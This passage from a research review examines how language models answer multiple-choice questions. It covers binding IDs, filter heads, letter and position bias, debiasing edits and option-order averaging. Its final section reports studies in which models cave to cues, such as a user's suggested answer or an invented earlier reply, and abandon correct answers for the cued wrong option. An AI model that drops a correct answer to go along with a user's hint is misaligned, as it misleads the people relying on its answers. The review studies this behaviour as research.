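Linking an option to its label is an example of a more general problem called binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

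They proposed that the model adds matching tags, called binding IDs, to the vectors of the two items in each pair. When asked about Bob, it retrieves the country with Bob's tag. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the two countries' tags. This reduced the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model from at least 99% to 3% or less. When they also swapped the people's tags, restoring the original pairs, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect. However, in one question-answering task, they found that the model linked items more directly, without binding IDs.

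The tags seem to depend on order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave models a list of seven boxes and their contents, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a direction in the activations along which the values increase with an item's place in the list, and called this place its ordering ID. In one example, moving the vector for Box Z one step along this direction made Llama-2 7B answer that the box contained the stone, and moving it two steps made it answer "map". Some steps repeated an item or skipped one, because each place covers a range of values. *MIB* based its place variable on the ordering ID.

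Place alone doesn't explain how models handle longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and found three ways of retrieving an item. They separated them with pairs of prompts like these:

```
Base:   Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea.
        What does Tim love?
Source: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea.
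        What does Ann love?
```

They copied the vector at the last token from the source run into the base run, just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what that vector encodes:

| Mechanism | What the copied vector encodes | Answer on the base prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The item that goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" itself | pie |

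With 20 groups of items, place almost entirely determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were items near the right place. A formula combining all three mechanisms reproduced one model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.44 for a formula using only place.

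Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test multiple-choice questions, but four options make a short list, so finding the letter by its place in the list may work well, as the benchmark scores suggest. Each label also comes before its option text. In their experiments, models relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the item to retrieve came first in its group, because the vector of an earlier word can't contain information about a later one. A model might therefore find "A" partly through a pointer to that label and partly by looking up what is in first place. The two-stage account would still hold, but the model would have more than one way to complete the second stage.

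Researchers have begun to look for these signals inside attention heads. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found small sets of directions that carry binding information in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. Binding IDs don't seem to require a transformer. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch and found that the emergence of binding IDs depended on varied training data rather than on the architecture.

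### When the options come before the question

A model can mark an option as right at the option's line break only if it has already read the question. If the options come first, their vectors can't contain this information, because attention heads can't attend to later tokens. Even when the question comes first, the model sometimes has to read a later option before it can judge an earlier one, for example when the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors.

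The forum post that repeated the Chinchilla analysis on Llama 3 models also compared prompts that put the question first with prompts that put the options first. Its author chose three combinations of model and task with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, scored 98.6% on ARC-Easy with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In all three cases, the heads with the largest direct effects were nearly the same in both orders, and the top heads had the same ranking. The author concluded that marks of correctness on the options can't be the main mechanism, since the models use similar heads when the options come first and no such marks can exist.

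They can't be the whole explanation, because the models also answer correctly with the options first. The similarity of the heads is weaker evidence about what happens with the question first. The study measured direct effects and attention, without intervening on the model. Late heads tend to have the largest direct effects, and the two-stage account predicts that these heads should be similar in both orders, since the model has to find a letter either way. The model could still use different earlier heads to select an option, or the same heads could receive different information. The heads may also look more similar than they usually are, because the author left out cases where changing the order reduced accuracy a lot.

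Interventions on related tasks do show a difference between putting the question first and putting it last. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-70B to pick an item of a given kind, such as a fruit, from a list. With the question last, a small set of middle-layer heads, which they call filter heads, compares the items with the requested kind. When they copied these heads' queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into one asking for a vehicle, the model picked the fruit from the new list in 86% of cases. With the question first, copying the queries almost never worked.

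They suspected that the model had already marked the matching item while reading the list. To test this, they chose a third item that was wrong in both prompts and replaced its vectors with vectors from a prompt where it was the right answer. The other items got vectors from prompts where they were wrong. They also copied the last two tokens' vectors from a run with another question. With the question first, the model consistently chose the third item when they copied those last tokens' vectors in early to middle layers. With the question last, marking the third item this way had little influence.

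The filter heads remain partly active when the question comes first. Queries copied from a question-first prompt into a question-last prompt still worked in about 40% of cases, so the model seems to use both methods at once, with the stored mark usually having more influence when it is available.

Filter heads also matter for multiple-choice questions. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question last and prevented 45 filter heads from reading the list, accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell to 0.4%. Doing the same to random heads had no effect. They tested planted marks only on a task without labelled options, so we don't know whether a mark would also control the letter.

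This could explain why the Llama 3 models had such similar lists of heads in both orders. Filter heads are in the middle layers and may act mostly through later components, so a ranking by direct effect could easily miss them. The late heads that produce the letter would then be the same in both orders, even though the model selected the option differently.

Models often find it harder to use information that comes after the options. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters on reading comprehension questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options, about as low as with no passage at all. Copying the option vectors from the passage-first run into the passage-last run raised accuracy by 6.0 points, about two fifths of the gap. Repeating the options after the passage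 raised it by 8.2 points.

Ok and Lee also blocked attention from the option tokens to a passage that came first. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, lower than when the passage came last, so the blocking probably disrupted more than the evaluation of the options. They moved the passage and not the question, so their test differs from putting the options before the question. But their patching result suggests that these models do much of their evaluation of the options as they process them, and can't do all of it at the last token instead.

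## What changes inside the model when the labels or the layout change?

When the options come before the question, a model has to process them without any information from the question. Replacing the labels A to D with 1 to 4, or line breaks with semicolons, removes no information the model needs, so the same components could work as before. Lieberum and colleagues found that in Chinchilla this was true of some changes but not others.

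### Chinchilla's heads on altered prompts

With the labels A to D, the correct-letter heads work just as well when their queries and keys are reduced to three directions. If these directions represent a label's place in the list, they should also work for other labels.

To test this, the researchers altered the prompts and computed the heads' attention from the same three directions. They patched this attention into a run on a different question and measured the loss, which is the negative log probability of the source prompt's correct answer. The loss is lower when the heads transfer more information about that answer.

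| Change to the prompt | Result with the three directions |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons instead of line breaks | Little difference |
| No introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | Heads seem to contribute nothing, and the model does badly even without patching |

The researchers concluded from the results with random letters that these directions encode some general information and some that is specific to A, B, C and D. But the test is a better check of the directions than of the heads, because the three directions came from prompts labelled A to D and so leave out anything the heads use only for other letters. The full heads may handle random letters better than the compressed version does.

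The result for numbers is harder to interpret because the wording also changed. Chinchilla's tokenizer would have turned "(1)" into a single token, so the researchers wrote "1:" instead. They also replaced "Answer: (" with "The correct number is number", and counted several forms of each answer, including words such as "one". In an informal check, they found that the values at the number labels seemed intact, so the heads could perhaps still have copied the right number, but the heads barely attended to those labels.

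### Why a weaker match matters

For L40 H62, one of the correct-letter heads, the researchers compared the queries and keys from altered prompts with the four clusters of keys from ordinary prompts, again after subtracting the averages. The keys usually pointed in nearly the same direction as before, and the queries mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original clusters. Their size along these directions changed more, and was largest for ordinary prompts and those with new separators or no introduction, smaller for random letters, and smallest for numbers.

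A smaller size matters because attention depends on the product of query and key, and the softmax function then exponentiates that product. Suppose the right label has a match of $s$, the other three have a match of 0, and we ignore all other tokens. The attention on the right label is:

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 3}$$

With $s = 4$, the right label gets 95% of the attention. If the query and the key both halve in length, $s$ falls to 1 and the right label gets only 48%, even though neither vector has changed direction.

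Shrinking alone can't explain the result for numbers, though. If $s$ fell to 0, each label would still get 25% of the attention in this example. For all four labels to get almost no attention, other tokens must match the query better. Lieberum and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the average query serves to find labels of any kind and that the numbers may not match it.

They offer two explanations for the weaker match with random letters. The directions may partly encode the letter's identity, or the model may have seen so few lists labelled X, P, B, G in training that it represents positions in them less strongly.

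### Labels that aren't in the prompt

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested newer and much smaller models with the labels Q/Z/R/X, O/E/B/P and 1/2/3/4. The worked examples used the same labels as the question, so the prompt already contained three answers in the required form. Most of the models could match colours to labels with both Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4.

Vocabulary projection showed that two of the models, Olmo 0724 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, first gave some probability to A, B, C and D when the prompt used either set of random letters instead. They then switched abruptly to the prompt's letters, Olmo at layer 29 of 32 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. With number labels, Olmo's scores for A to D stayed negligible throughout.

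Patching the residual stream at the last token also pointed to layer 29 in Olmo. When both prompts used the labels A to D but had the right option in different places, patching changed the answer from layer 24 onwards. When the source prompt used random letters, patching made Olmo clearly favour the new letter only from layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues took this as evidence that Olmo selects unusual labels in later layers, which could explain why some models struggle with them.

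However, they found the same delay when they patched from a prompt labelled A to D into one labelled 1 to 4, even though numbers are common labels. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the place of the right option and layer 29 the label found there. If so, copying the place from one prompt to the other would change nothing, because the right option was in the same place in both.

This reading fits the two stages that Wong and colleagues propose and the interventions in *MIB*, which changed place and label separately in other models. But it weakens the evidence that unusual letters take Olmo longer. The difference between layers 24 and 29 could come from the choice of prompt pairs, since one kind of pair changes the place and the other changes the labels. Patching between two Q/Z/R/X prompts with the right option in different places would help settle this. If layer 24 encodes place whatever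 the labels are, patching it should change the answer there too.

The early scores for A to D are better evidence that the model treats random letters differently, because they don't depend on the choice of source prompt. But these scores may be a by-product that later layers overwrite, and projection can't rule this out.

### With and without worked examples

Worked examples also change what the last layers do. Olmo gives the chosen label nearly all the probability only when the prompt includes three examples, although its accuracy is similar without them. With the examples, layers 29 to 31 raise the logits of all four labels, and the chosen label's most. Accuracy compares only the four labels, so it doesn't measure how much more likely they are than other tokens. The examples seem to help Olmo answer with a label more than they help it choose the right one.

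This can distort comparisons between components. Suppose the four labels together receive 20% of the probability without examples and nearly 100% with examples. A patch that only moves probability from one label to another can change a label's probability by at most 20 percentage points without examples, but by nearly 100 with them. The same head could therefore look far more important with examples, even if it changed the logit difference by the same amount.

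### When a label and its bracket share a token

Some format changes alter the tokens themselves. Rosenthal and colleagues found that when the tokenizer merged a label with its punctuation, accuracy on image questions fell by an average of 43.4% in LLaVA-1.5, 30.6% in LLaVA-OV, 18.3% in Qwen2-VL and 5.0% in Phi-3.5. It rose slightly in Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL.

Three of these models use the same type of tokenizer, which splits "(a)" into two tokens, so the letter shares a token with a bracket. In "a)" the letter has its own token. The table shows their accuracy when commas separate the options on A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about images. The last column shows the share of outputs that were valid labels.

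| Model | "A)" | "(A)" | "a)" | "(a)" | Valid outputs with "(a)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 84.3% | 65.9% | 85.1% | 35.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.2% | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.4% | 100% |

A merged token doesn't always lower accuracy. LLaVA-OV is as accurate with "(A)" as with "A)", and Qwen2.5-VL loses no accuracy in either case. In Qwen2.5-VL, the embedding of a merged token (the vector that enters the first layer) is also quite unlike that of the bare letter, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24, so the model's layers must somehow recover which letter the token contains. In Phi-4, the other model that lost no accuracy, the similarity is 0.61.

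Most of the lost accuracy in the table comes from invalid outputs, although Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that these played only a minor role across their whole study. They counted an answer only if it exactly matched the label, so "a)" was wrong even if a was the right option. With "(a)", LLaVA-OV and Qwen2-VL gave few valid answers, but 87% and 81% of those were correct. The models may have found the right option and then copied the merged token, which includes the bracket. We can't be sure, because the questions with valid answers may have been easier than the rest.

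If a head copies "(a" instead of "a", a score based on the logit of "a" will make the head look as if it has stopped working, even though it may still be attending to the right place and copying what it finds there.

### How sharply heads attend to different labels

Even when every label has its own token, some sets of labels work better than others. Rosenthal and colleagues looked for a reason in the attention heads of Qwen2.5-VL. For each head, they measured the margin between the labels with the most and second-most attention. They listed the ten heads with the largest margins for each of four label sets and kept the four heads that appeared on every list. The table shows these heads' margins and the model's accuracy on questions about high-resolution images. The Greek labels, which they added afterwards, were the words alpha, beta, gamma and delta.

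| Labels | Attention margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.1% |
| Uppercase letters | 0.648 | 79.6% |
| Greek letter names | 0.620 | 76.7% |
| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.5% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.3% |

The correlation between margin and accuracy is 0.93 both here and on A-OKVQA, but this is weak evidence because there are only four or five label sets. On A-OKVQA, accuracy varied by less than two points, and Roman numerals did slightly better than numbers despite a smaller margin.

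The evidence is also purely correlational, and a head can have a large margin while attending to the wrong label. The selection rule kept only heads that attend sharply under all four label sets. It would exclude any head that matters only when the labels are numbers, so the results can't show whether other heads take over when the labels change.

The results with Greek labels help test one explanation for Chinchilla's weaker match, that it depends on how often a model has seen the labels. Greek labels are probably rare in multiple-choice questions, yet Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better with them than with numbers. Phi-4 scored 70.9% with Greek labels, 71.6% with numbers and 62.0% with Roman numerals. With the labels key, desk, tree and sea, accuracy fell to 60.8% in Qwen2.5-VL and 45.0% in Phi-4. How often a model has seen the labels therefore can't be the whole explanation. A familiar order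 may help, which would fit heads that pick out a position in a list, but the meanings of ordinary nouns could also interfere with the choice.

### Unchanged, weakened or replaced

When the format changes, the same components could keep their role, have a weaker effect, or give way to other components. The best evidence for components keeping their role comes from the filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found in Llama-70B. They located these heads using English prompts with all the items on one line. Copying the same heads' queries still made the model select the intended item when the list had a different layout or was in another language.

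Filter heads also transferred between tasks. The researchers located them separately for four selection tasks, one of them multiple choice, and tested each set on the other three. The patched model picked the intended item at least 70% of the time. Because these tests are interventions, they show that the heads can perform the same function in each format. In Chinchilla, the patches with new separators or without the introduction show this for the correct-letter heads too. The two studies cover different steps, since filter heads select an item and correct-letter heads find its label.

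The main evidence that a change of format can weaken an existing mechanism comes from Chinchilla with random letters as labels. Patching showed that the original three directions carried less of the information about the answer, and the geometry suggests why. The smaller attention margins in Qwen2.5-VL fit this pattern, but no intervention tested whether weaker attention lowered its accuracy.

None of these experiments clearly shows other components taking over. With number labels, Chinchilla's correct-letter heads seemed to stop contributing, but the model then did the task badly, so nothing replaced them effectively. When the labels are Q/Z/R/X, Olmo switches from A/B/C/D to those letters at layer 29, but attention in that layer also helps to separate the letters on ordinary prompts. The same heads might do both. To show a replacement, researchers would have to ablate individual heads under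 both sets of labels and find some that the model needs for Q/Z/R/X but not for A/B/C/D.

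## Which components favour a letter or position whatever the options say?

Several of Chinchilla's heads attend mostly to one fixed label, apparently regardless of which option is correct. Components like these could make a model keep picking the same letter. Researchers have traced such preferences to particular heads and weights in a few models and tried to remove them, but it isn't always clear which preference they removed.

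### Letter or place

A model that answers "A" too often may favour the letter A (label bias) or whichever option comes first (position bias). In an ordinary prompt the first option is always A, so we can't tell the two apart. Suppose a model knows the answer to only the third of four questions and uses a fixed preference to answer the rest. The table shows which option it picks with the usual labels and with the labels reversed but the option texts left in place.

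| Question | Right option | Labels A, B, C, D | Labels D, C, B, A, model favours the letter A | Labels D, C, B, A, model favours first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First | Fourth | First |
| 2 | Second | First | Fourth | First |
| 3 | Third | Third | Third | Third |
| 4 | Fourth | First | Fourth | First |

Only the reversed labels separate the two preferences. Accuracy is no help, because the model gets two questions right in every column.

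The model might also pick the first option because it wrongly treats that option's text as correct. Moving the texts would rule this out, but reversing the labels wouldn't. Many tests rotate the texts and keep the labels in the order A to D. The letter A then stays in first place, so these tests can't distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the position, as Ok and colleagues point out. Researchers have to move the texts and the labels separately to distinguish all three explanations.

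Some evidence suggests that the letters themselves contribute to the bias. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that removing the labels notably reduced it. But this also changed the form of the answer, which then had to be chosen by comparing the probabilities of the option texts, and accuracy usually fell. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly did little to reduce the bias.

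Labels can also weaken a preference for first place. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked models to write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the right answer. Llama models tended to put it at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. When the models wrote the options without labels, the right answer moved towards first place. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, since writing options and choosing between them are different tasks.

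Tang and colleagues also intervened on Llama-3.2-3B. They computed the average difference in the residual stream between questions with the right answer at B and questions with it at A, then added this difference while the model was writing a question. At the best layer, just over 22% of the answers that had been at A moved to B. The intervention replaces one preference with another. Because B is always second, we can't tell whether the added direction represents the letter or the position.

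### Heads that respond to a change of labels

Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, looked for the heads behind option symbol bias, their term for accuracy that depends on the set of labels. This differs from favouring one letter within a set. They tested five Llama and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU and on RACE, a collection of reading comprehension questions for middle and high schools. Mistral-7B got 80% of the middle-school questions right with the labels A to D, but only 54% with i to iv.

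They found the heads by path patching. The base and source prompts contained the same question with different labels, such as A to D in one and 1 to 4 in the other. They replaced one head's output at a time, held the other heads at their base values, and computed:

$$e = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{patched}} - \text{logit}_{\text{base}}}{\text{logit}_{\text{base}} - \text{logit}_{\text{source}}}$$

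A value of −0.04 means that the patch moved the logit 4% of the way from its base value to its source value. The researchers used this as the threshold for a key head. Few heads passed it, and in LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, nearly all the key heads were in layers 15 to 25. The two strongest, L18 H31 and L24 H29, attend from the last token mainly to the four labels, and L18 H31 attends most to the label the model then outputs. Two heads with much weaker effects spread their attention over the question and the option texts.

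This intervention doesn't show that the key heads cause the bias. When the labels change from letters to numbers, the correct label changes too, for example from "B" to "2". A head that always copies the correct label would carry this change and get a large score, even though it isn't biased. The key heads may be LLaMA2's version of Chinchilla's correct-letter heads.

Ablation is a better test. When Yang and colleagues set the 32 strongest heads in LLaMA2-7B to zero, accuracy rose in 7 of the 12 combinations of label set and dataset. With Roman numerals, where the unmodified model was barely above chance, it rose on every dataset, but it fell by an average of 0.7 points across the other three label sets. So these heads seem to lower accuracy with Roman numerals and raise it slightly with more familiar labels.

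Their debiasing method, CEDE (causal effect driven debiasing), assumes that a head's output $v$ is the sum of a constant bias and a part that depends on the answer. Averaged over many questions, the second part should cancel, so the average output $\bar v$ should be the bias. They estimated $\bar v$ from 1,000 questions and changed each of the 32 heads' outputs to:

$$v' = v + \alpha e'(v - \bar v) = \bar v + (1 + \alpha e')(v - \bar v)$$

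Here $\alpha$ is 20, and $e'$ is a weight based on the head's patching score, with an average of 1 over the 32 heads. The second form rearranges the first and shows that the method keeps $\bar v$ rather than subtracting the bias, and multiplies the rest by 21 for a head of average weight. If such a head adds 3 to A on every question and 0.5 to B on a particular question, the edited head still adds 3 to A but adds 10.5 to B on that question.

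| LLaMA2-7B accuracy (%) | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, before | 36.5 | 25.5 | 37.6 | 39.1 | 14 |
| MMLU, after | 38.1 | 35.9 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 4 |
| RACE middle school, before | 46.9 | 26.0 | 39.1 | 49.5 | 23 |
| RACE middle school, after | 49.0 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 49.8 | 12 |
| RACE high school, before | 39.4 | 27.2 | 31.0 | 41.2 | 14 |
| RACE high school, after | 40.6 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 42.7 | 10 |

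CEDE narrows the gap between label sets on all three tests but doesn't close it. Most of the change comes from Roman numerals, which gain 5 to 13 points, while the other labels change by −1 to +3 points. Setting the same heads to zero reduces the gaps to 6, 11 and 11 points, which is nearly as good as CEDE on the high-school questions and slightly better on the middle-school ones. CEDE has a clearer advantage in average accuracy, which it raises by about 3 points.

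We don't know how well the method works on other models, benchmarks or label sets. Yang and colleagues applied it only to LLaMA2-7B, and they estimated $\bar v$ from the same benchmarks and four label sets they used for testing. They also measured only accuracy, so the edited model could still favour the first label of each set.

### Editing the weights that favour A

Li and Gao (2025), in *Anchored Answers*, studied a preference for one letter in the four sizes of GPT-2. They used five datasets with two to five options per question, and kept only questions whose right answer wasn't A. GPT-2 Large still answered "A" on at least 97% of the questions in every dataset. The smallest model did so on 32 to 63%, depending on the dataset.

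They traced much of this to the MLP layers. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$m = \sum_n k_n v_n$$

The value vectors $v_n$ are part of the model, and only their weights $k_n$ depend on the prompt. A vector that raises the score of "A" therefore does so whenever its weight is large, whatever the options are. Li and Gao used vocabulary projection to find the late layers that most favoured "A" over the right letter, and then the value vectors responsible.

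The tokens that these vectors raise most include "a", "an" and "another" in GPT-2 Medium, and for one vector in GPT-2 Small they are "The", "This", "A" and "There". The vectors may have learned to predict an article or the start of a sentence, and may raise the label A only because it is spelled the same way. The preference would then be for the token rather than for first place. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because A came first in all the prompts, but repeating it with other labels would be a simple test.

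To remove the preference, the researchers changed one value vector at a time, using rows of the unembedding matrix:

$$v' = v - w_A + 8\,w_{B/C/D/E}$$

With the best vector, GPT-2 Small got 100% on all five datasets, including ARC-Challenge. Removing a bias can't explain this score, because a model of this size doesn't know the answers to these science questions. Elsewhere in the paper, B/C/D/E stands for the right letter. If it does here too, the edit supplies the answer. Li and Gao say they evaluated the edited models without access to the right answers, but a single fixed edit that pushed towards one letter would give the wrong answer whenever another letter was right.

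Accuracy also depends heavily on the strength of the added term. For another vector in GPT-2 Small, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, rose from 12% to 26%, 46% and 60% as Li and Gao raised the multiplier from 5 to 6, 7 and 8. They subtracted the same amount of A each time, so the gains came mostly from pushing towards other letters. No test question had A as its right answer, so a model that could no longer answer "A" would have lost no accuracy.

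Li and Gao also swapped a late head's attention to A with its attention to the right label. In GPT-2 Medium, this gave over 90% accuracy on a two-option task but under 2% on CommonsenseQA. It had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL. The swap also requires knowing the right answer. Adding one worked example to the prompt, without changing the model, gave average accuracies of 23 to 47%, depending on the model.

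The evidence that these value vectors cause the bias is therefore mostly correlational. Projection shows that they favour A, but the main intervention changes too much at once. Setting the same vectors to zero, on a set of questions where A is sometimes correct, would be a more convincing test. The intervention also had moderate side effects, such as raising GPT-2 Small's perplexity on ordinary text from 31.2 to 33.5 (lower is better).

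Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, removed parameters that contribute to the bias without replacing them, so their method can't supply an answer in this way. They also added an extra answer choice to the prompt, which doesn't require access to the weights. Both methods reduced the bias and raised accuracy in three models on several datasets. They measured bias by comparing how often a model picks each letter with how often that letter is right. This measure can detect a preference for A, but not whether the model favours the letter or the first position.

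### Reading the answer from a head

If later parts of a model add a bias, it might help to read the answer before they act. This is the idea behind the select-and-copy heads of Tulchinskii and colleagues, which score option $i$ by matching the last token's query, $q_N$, with the key at the line break after the option, $k_{t_i}$:

$$S_i = q_N \cdot k_{t_i}$$

If the four scores are 1.2, 3.4, 0.8 and 2.9, the head's answer is B, even if the model outputs "A". Llama models normally rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so the match also depends on the distance between them. The score omits this rotation, which removes one possible source of position bias, but the key may still contain information about the option's place in the list.

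The researchers used 5% of each dataset to find the head that was right most often, then tested that head on the rest. They also shuffled the options and counted how many questions the method got right in both orders. The results below are for prompts without worked examples.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, output | Accuracy, head | Right in both orders, output | Right in both orders, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
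| Llama 3 8B, HellaSwag | 33.5% | 60.9% | 15.8% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 60.3% | 61.0% | 50.4% | 51.5% |
| LLaMA2 70B, HellaSwag | 71.6% | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| LLaMA2 70B, MMLU | 59.7% | 56.7% | 48.5% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, MMLU | 75.3% | 74.5% | 68.8% | 66.0% |

The gains are large when the model's own output is poor and disappear when it is good. For LLaMA2 70B on MMLU, the head is less accurate and less stable than the output. The prompts included two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct and may have lowered the output's accuracy. The figures for both orders don't measure stability alone, because the researchers selected the best head again after shuffling and could have chosen a different one.

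Reading the answer from an attention head doesn't remove letter bias, because the heads are biased too. In LLaMA2-7B, L14 H20 leans towards A and D, and L14 H24 towards B and C. These were the two most reliable heads across the four datasets, and both were less biased when the prompt included worked examples. Adding their scores might partly cancel the biases, but the researchers always used a single head.

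They also selected heads without using the right answers. They scored each head by multiplying its average attention to the line breaks by the share of questions on which it didn't pick its most frequent option. A head that always picks the same option scores zero, so the score excludes the most biased heads. In LLaMA2-7B, the four best heads all scored in the top 20.

The first selection method is correlational, but zeroing only ten of the best heads in LLaMA2-7B and Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy sharply on most datasets, far more than zeroing random heads from the middle layers did. Sun and colleagues later used patching in four other models and confirmed that heads reading these line breaks can change the answer. They didn't test whether a head's choice is less biased than the model's output, so the evidence for that claim still comes mainly from the original study.

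### Averaging over option orders

We can also reduce these biases without looking inside the model, by asking each question in several orders and combining the answers. Suppose a model adds a fixed amount to each letter's log score, whatever the option says. If we ask a four-option question in one order and then in reverse, the option at A moves to D. When we add up that option's two log scores, the total includes the fixed amounts for A and D. Similarly, the totals for the options at B and C each include the fixed amounts for B and C.

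| Preference for A, B, C, D | Total added to the options that start at A, B, C, D |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 2 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 2, −2, −2, 2 |

Averaging over the original and reversed orders cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but not a preference for A alone, which still favours the options that started at A and D. Averaging over all four rotations cancels both, because each option appears once under each letter. It also cancels a fixed preference for any position, so we don't need to know whether the model's bias is towards letters or positions. This takes four runs per question, and a preference that varies with the question can remain.

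Ok and colleagues compared the two-order method with PriDe, which estimates a model's average preference for each letter from a small sample of reordered questions, then divides that preference out of its predictions on the remaining questions. The first column below shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letters for the right answer. The last column shows the change in the share of questions for which a model picks the same wrong option in every order.

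| Method | Best minus worst letter | Change in accuracy | Change in consistently wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Original and reversed order | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then both orders | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe barely changed the number of questions whose answers varied with option order, while combining two orders cut it by about a third. But the model settled on a wrong option for many of these questions. In nine out of ten such cases, it had already chosen that option more often than any other across the different orders, so removing the effect of order only made its mistake consistent.

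Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, reorder the options during training instead, using a form of reinforcement learning. Neither this method nor averaging identifies the components behind a bias, but averaging could help check proposed ones. If a component is the whole source of a fixed preference for A, removing it should change the answers in about the same way as averaging over all four rotations. Li and Gao compared their edit with worked examples rather than with averaging, and Yang and colleagues compared theirs with ablation.

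## Which components let a hint in the prompt change the answer?

Researchers call a hint such as "I think the answer is B" a cue. Cues push the model towards whichever option they name, even on questions it would otherwise get right, whereas a fixed preference for A favours the same letter on every question. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) searched for the attention heads that let cues change answers, and examined how training affects those heads.

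### Four kinds of cue

Their questions come from a test suite that Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Each question has a version without a cue and a version with a cue that points to a wrong option. On the power-failure question, where A is right, cues pointing to B could look like this:

| Cue | Example |
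|---|---|
| Suggested answer | The user writes "I think the answer is B." |
| Prior commitment | The prompt includes an invented earlier reply in which the model chose B |
| Distractor fact | The prompt adds something irrelevant about option B, such as "Some hats have a wide brim." |
| Wrong worked example | The same question appears earlier in the prompt, with B given as its answer |

A flip is a question that the model answers correctly without the cue but answers with the cued option when the cue is present. The caving rate is the share of initially correct answers that flip. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without a cue, and with the cue it switches to the cued option on 24 of those and to other wrong options on 6. Only the 24 are flips, so the caving rate is 24/60, or 40%. In models tuned to act as assistants, caving rates ranged from 4% to 98%, depending on the model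 and the cue. Gupta and colleagues also measured susceptibility, which is how much the cue raises the probability of the cued option, even if the answer doesn't change.

### Eight heads that reverse most flips

The researchers patched each head at the last token, with the uncued question as the source prompt, and ranked the heads by how many flips this changed back to the right answer. They then patched the eight top-ranked heads together on other flips.

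| Model | Flips reversed by the top 8 heads | By the top 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The figure for Llama may be slightly too high, because a fifth of its test flips were also used to rank the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect is spread over more heads.

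These results pool the four cue types, so each type could rely on different heads. To check, the researchers ranked the heads on three types and tested the top eight on the fourth. Those heads still reversed 81 to 98% of the flips in Llama and 60 to 75% in Gemma-2-9B, so the cue types share most of their heads.

No single head seems necessary for the model to cave to the hint. In four of five models, replacing the best head's output with its average lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than doing the same to a random head.

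### Readers and writers

Gupta and colleagues named the heads according to where they attend from the last token. They call a head a reader if its strongest attention falls most often on the cued letter, and a writer if patching it reverses many flips but its strongest attention is usually elsewhere. The names suggest that readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers, which then change the answer.

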